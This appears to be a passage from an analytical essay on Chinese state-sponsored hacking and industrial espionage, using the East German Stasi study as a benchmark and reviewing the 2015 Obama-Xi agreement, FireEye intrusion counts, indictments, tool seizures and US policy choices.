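The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that East Germany was building up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis twice, once using only informants who were already active at the start of the period and once using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. The effect was somewhat larger both times.

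The total gain was still modest. If East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, the published estimate means it would have been about 30 percent as productive without the spying. The 2017 draft estimated a much smaller effect, which would make that figure about 34 percent, so the result seems to depend a lot on the method.

The gain was larger in electronics, the Stasi's main target. According to the draft, West German electronics companies were about 5.2 times as productive as East German ones in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as productive without the espionage. East German companies could ask the Stasi for the technology they wanted. In November 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 one informant delivered manufacturing information and a memory chip,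 and another acquired the technology for making it.

The spying also harmed research, because industries that received more stolen information tended to do less of their own. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole program a failure for this reason and because secrecy got in the way of good science. Glitz and Meyersson agree about the damage to research but think the gains outweighed it.

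### Does the result apply to China?

The Barcelona School of Economics' summary, *The benefits of industrial espionage*, gives three reasons for caution in applying its East German findings today. East Germany had a planned economy, the West had imposed a broad trade embargo on it, and spying technology has changed since. It argues that the findings still apply, especially to countries with strong central governments such as China, because turning new information into productivity may work much as it did then.

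The embargo is probably the most important difference. An East German engineer often had no legal way to get Western technology, whereas a Chinese company can usually buy foreign products, hire foreign-trained staff and read published research. Stolen files add less when a company has these alternatives. However, American export controls have made China's position in advanced chips more like East Germany's.

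The study also found that espionage helped most in East German industries that were already close to the West German level. China is much closer to the frontier in AI than East Germany ever was in computers, so it may be able to do more with what it steals. Gilli and Gilli would expect the same, since they think imitators need capable industries of their own.

Nearly all the benefit East Germany got from spying came from a few high-quality items. The median informant supplied only four pieces of information in total. The amount of data hackers copy is therefore a poor guide to its value, and a hacker who copies terabytes at random may be less useful than an engineer who knows which drawings matter.

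The information also has to reach somebody who can use it. The Stasi, for example, had a branch office inside Carl Zeiss Jena. In China, i-Soon's known customers were bureaus of the MSS and the police, which don't make chips. According to the Justice Department, contractors sell some of what they steal to other buyers because the government isn't interested in it. The MSS may have good channels to Chinese companies, but the public knows very little about them.

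### China's own research

China also spends heavily on its own research and development, over 3.6 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) in 2024 by official figures. That was nearly 2.7 percent of its GDP, a share that has risen for years while the hacking continued. If theft were crowding out Chinese research, as it did in East Germany, that share would probably have stagnated, although it might have risen even faster without the theft.

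Some Chinese results are hard to explain by theft because nobody else had them first. In 2016 China launched Micius, the first satellite built for quantum communication experiments, and used it in 2017 to send encryption keys to the ground. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method that greatly reduces the memory a language model needs while answering. American companies might have had something similar in secret, but no one has shown that DeepSeek took it from them.

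Stolen technology may still be important to China. A country with many good engineers can learn more from a stolen design than one with few, and the engineers' own work then makes the theft harder to see. Nobody can tell from a successful Chinese chip how much of it came from hacking.

### How much does theft cost the victims?

Estimates of the losses vary widely. In their draft, Glitz and Meyersson cite a 2013 FBI figure of $19 billion a year for the United States, which they place at the lower end of the range. In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private American panel, put the cost at $225 billion to $600 billion a year.

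The commission's upper figure is more than 30 times the FBI's. It includes counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets, whatever country the thieves are from. Most of it comes from assuming that trade-secret theft costs 1 to 3 percent of GDP. The commission took that range from a 2014 study, which arrived at it partly by comparing trade-secret theft with other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and drug trafficking. The estimate is closer to an educated guess than a measurement, and nobody can extract a figure for Chinese state hacking from it.

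A 2018 report put the cost of cybertheft to the European Union at up to €60 billion in lost growth and 289,000 jobs, but it relied heavily on the East German study, according to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*. That study measured East Germany's gains from theft and found no effect on productivity growth in West German industry, perhaps because East German companies hardly competed with West German ones. Chinese companies do compete with American and European ones, so the victims of Chinese theft may well lose more, but the East German data can't show how much.

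Even a single theft is hard to value. If hackers copy a chip design that cost $500 million to develop, the designer still has the original. It loses nothing if nobody uses the copy, but it could lose more than $500 million if a rival uses the copy to take its customers.

### The 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise did not cover spying on each other's governments and armies.

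*Redline Drawn* (2016), published in June by the American security company FireEye, has the best count of suspected Chinese break-ins from early 2013 to May 2016. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or supporting its interests. In that time they broke into 262 networks, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number of break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

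Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise. But NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that a senior Obama administration official said the administration was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

Chip companies remained a target. In April and May 2016, three Chinese groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. FireEye did not see them take any data, but other groups had stolen data from chip companies as recently as July 2015.

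### Why did the number fall?

The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. FireEye thought several causes had contributed.

| Possible cause | Date | Does the timing fit? |
|---|---|---|
| FireEye's public report on the army's Unit 61398 | February 2013 | Only with a delay of over a year |
| Xi's campaign against corruption, including officials who used state resources for their own ends | From 2013 | Yes, if it worked gradually |
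| US charges against five officers of the unit | May 2014 | Yes |
| Threat of US sanctions | August and September 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but it fits a further drop before Xi's visit |
| The agreement | September 2015 | Too late to start the fall |
| Reorganization of the army's hacking units | December 2015 | Too late, unless units cut back in advance |
| Better concealment | Late 2014, for at least one group | Yes, for part of the fall |

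The charges against the officers fit the timing best, but they came during Xi's campaign against corruption, and one can't separate their effects with a single series of numbers. An officer who hacked companies on the side for money might have stopped because he feared the corruption campaign rather than US charges.

Concealment is the most troubling explanation, because the hacking may then have fallen much less than the count. FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about. The blog emptywheel objected that the recent numbers might rise once companies discovered hacks that had begun months or years earlier. APT10, for example, was breaking into outsourcing companies throughout this period, and the public learned of the campaign only in April 2017. The victims of Brickstorm took 393 days on average to notice it, and at that rate a company breached in May 2016 would have found out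 in June 2017.

Still, better hiding is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90 percent. FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, and one group used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016. The company also had no obvious interest in announcing that its customers were safer. It cut the midpoint of its 2016 revenue forecast from about $795 million to about $722 million, partly because attacks had become less work to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

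One group that had broken into several American organizations until 2014 seems to have stopped, but it went on to hack organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. The shift only partly protects American chip designs, because many of them are in Taiwan.

The improvement didn't last. Chimera entered NXP's network in late 2017, and when US officials charged two members of APT10 in December 2018, they accused China of breaking the agreement. Most of the later cases involve the MSS and its contractors rather than the army, so the reorganization may have shifted hacking to them as much as reduced it. FireEye's count ends in May 2016, and there seems to be no comparable public count for later years.

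### Indictments and arrests

US prosecutors have charged many Chinese hackers since 2014, but few have appeared in an American court. One exception is Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom police arrested in Canada. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft.

Xu Zewei, whom Italian police arrested in Milan, is the most important recent exception. An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that Giorgia Meloni's government could extradite him to the United States, and the government decided to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). He denied the accusations, NTD's *Italy Extradites to US a Chinese National Suspected of Hacking for Beijing* reported. At the end of April he was in custody in Houston awaiting a detention hearing.

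The Justice Department describes the alleged chain of command in unusual detail. It says that on about 19 February 2020, Xu told an officer of the MSS's Shanghai bureau that he had hacked a research university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to open the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. If the case goes to trial, the defense could challenge this evidence of state direction, something that has rarely happened in a hacking case.

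Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that other contractors who do the same "face the same risk", but this applies mainly to those who travel to countries that extradite to the United States. The think tank FDD (2026) called Xu's extradition rare and noted that it came during a marked increase in Chinese hacking of American targets. Engineers who want to travel to Europe might still turn down jobs at companies like Xu's, but nobody has published evidence that many have.

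### Seizures, sanctions and warnings

Integrity Technology Group's history suggests that a hacking contractor can survive a lot of American pressure. US officials disrupted its botnet, Raptor Train, in September 2024, and the Treasury Department sanctioned the company in January 2025. On 8 October 2026 the government seized two more of its tools, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026). Microscan searched networks for flaws, and FishHub helped hackers send deceptive emails.

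A US attorney called the seizure "our second disruption of Integrity Tech's massive operations in as many years" and said it sent a clear message. The need for a second disruption shows that the first didn't put the company out of business. The seizure may still have been worthwhile because, according to *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools* (Arghire, 2026), other Chinese groups also used the tools. The hackers lose time and money with each seizure, but the government has not said how long they take to rebuild.

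The United States has been reluctant to punish the Chinese government itself. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Washington had halted plans to sanction the MSS over the Salt Typhoon intrusions to protect a trade truce. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concluded that the administration cared more about managing trade with Beijing than striking back at Chinese hackers. Before a presidential meeting planned for April 2026, the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American business and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centers, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

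The US has not punished the Chinese spy ministry it blames for much of the hacking, but in October 2026 it did impose sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which involved no hacking. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in Ding's startup or its venture capital backer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A law from January 2023 requires such sanctions for significant thefts of trade secrets.

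Public warnings take fewer resources and help defenders look for the right traces, but hackers can also learn from them what to change. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favorite tool, the group built replacements that were harder to detect, according to FireEye. It also kept using some of the exposed tools, presumably because they still worked against enough victims who had not read the report.

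### Deter, defend or bargain?

Supporters of deterrence can point out that Xi signed the 2015 agreement only weeks after news that Washington was preparing sanctions. They can also argue that deterrence since then has gone untried more than it has failed, because China has little reason to fear sanctions that the United States keeps postponing. Their reading of 2015 is fair, but China can retaliate, and the halted sanctions suggest that Beijing now deters Washington at least as much as Washington deters Beijing.

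Better defense is worthwhile whatever Beijing wants, because a patched gateway keeps out criminals as well as the MSS, even if nobody identifies the attacker. NASA stopped QTFY in 2019 with an ordinary patch, and Microsoft could have prevented the theft of government email in 2023 by retiring an old key on time. But a company can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, and it may spend too little on security unless a law requires more.

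Others think that states will always spy and that only commercial theft is worth bargaining over. After Chinese hackers took the records of millions of US government employees in 2015, Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect them. He considered the records a legitimate target for an intelligence service. On this view, the 2015 agreement was sensible because China agreed to give up only commercial theft, which the United States says it doesn't commit itself.

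The two kinds of spying are hard to tell apart. FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve an army or a company equally well, and wrote that it couldn't classify such thefts without knowing how the data was used. The theft of a frontier AI model would be even harder to classify. The MSS could use the stolen copy to find flaws in American networks and also let a Chinese company train its own model on the copy's answers, and American negotiators would probably see neither use.
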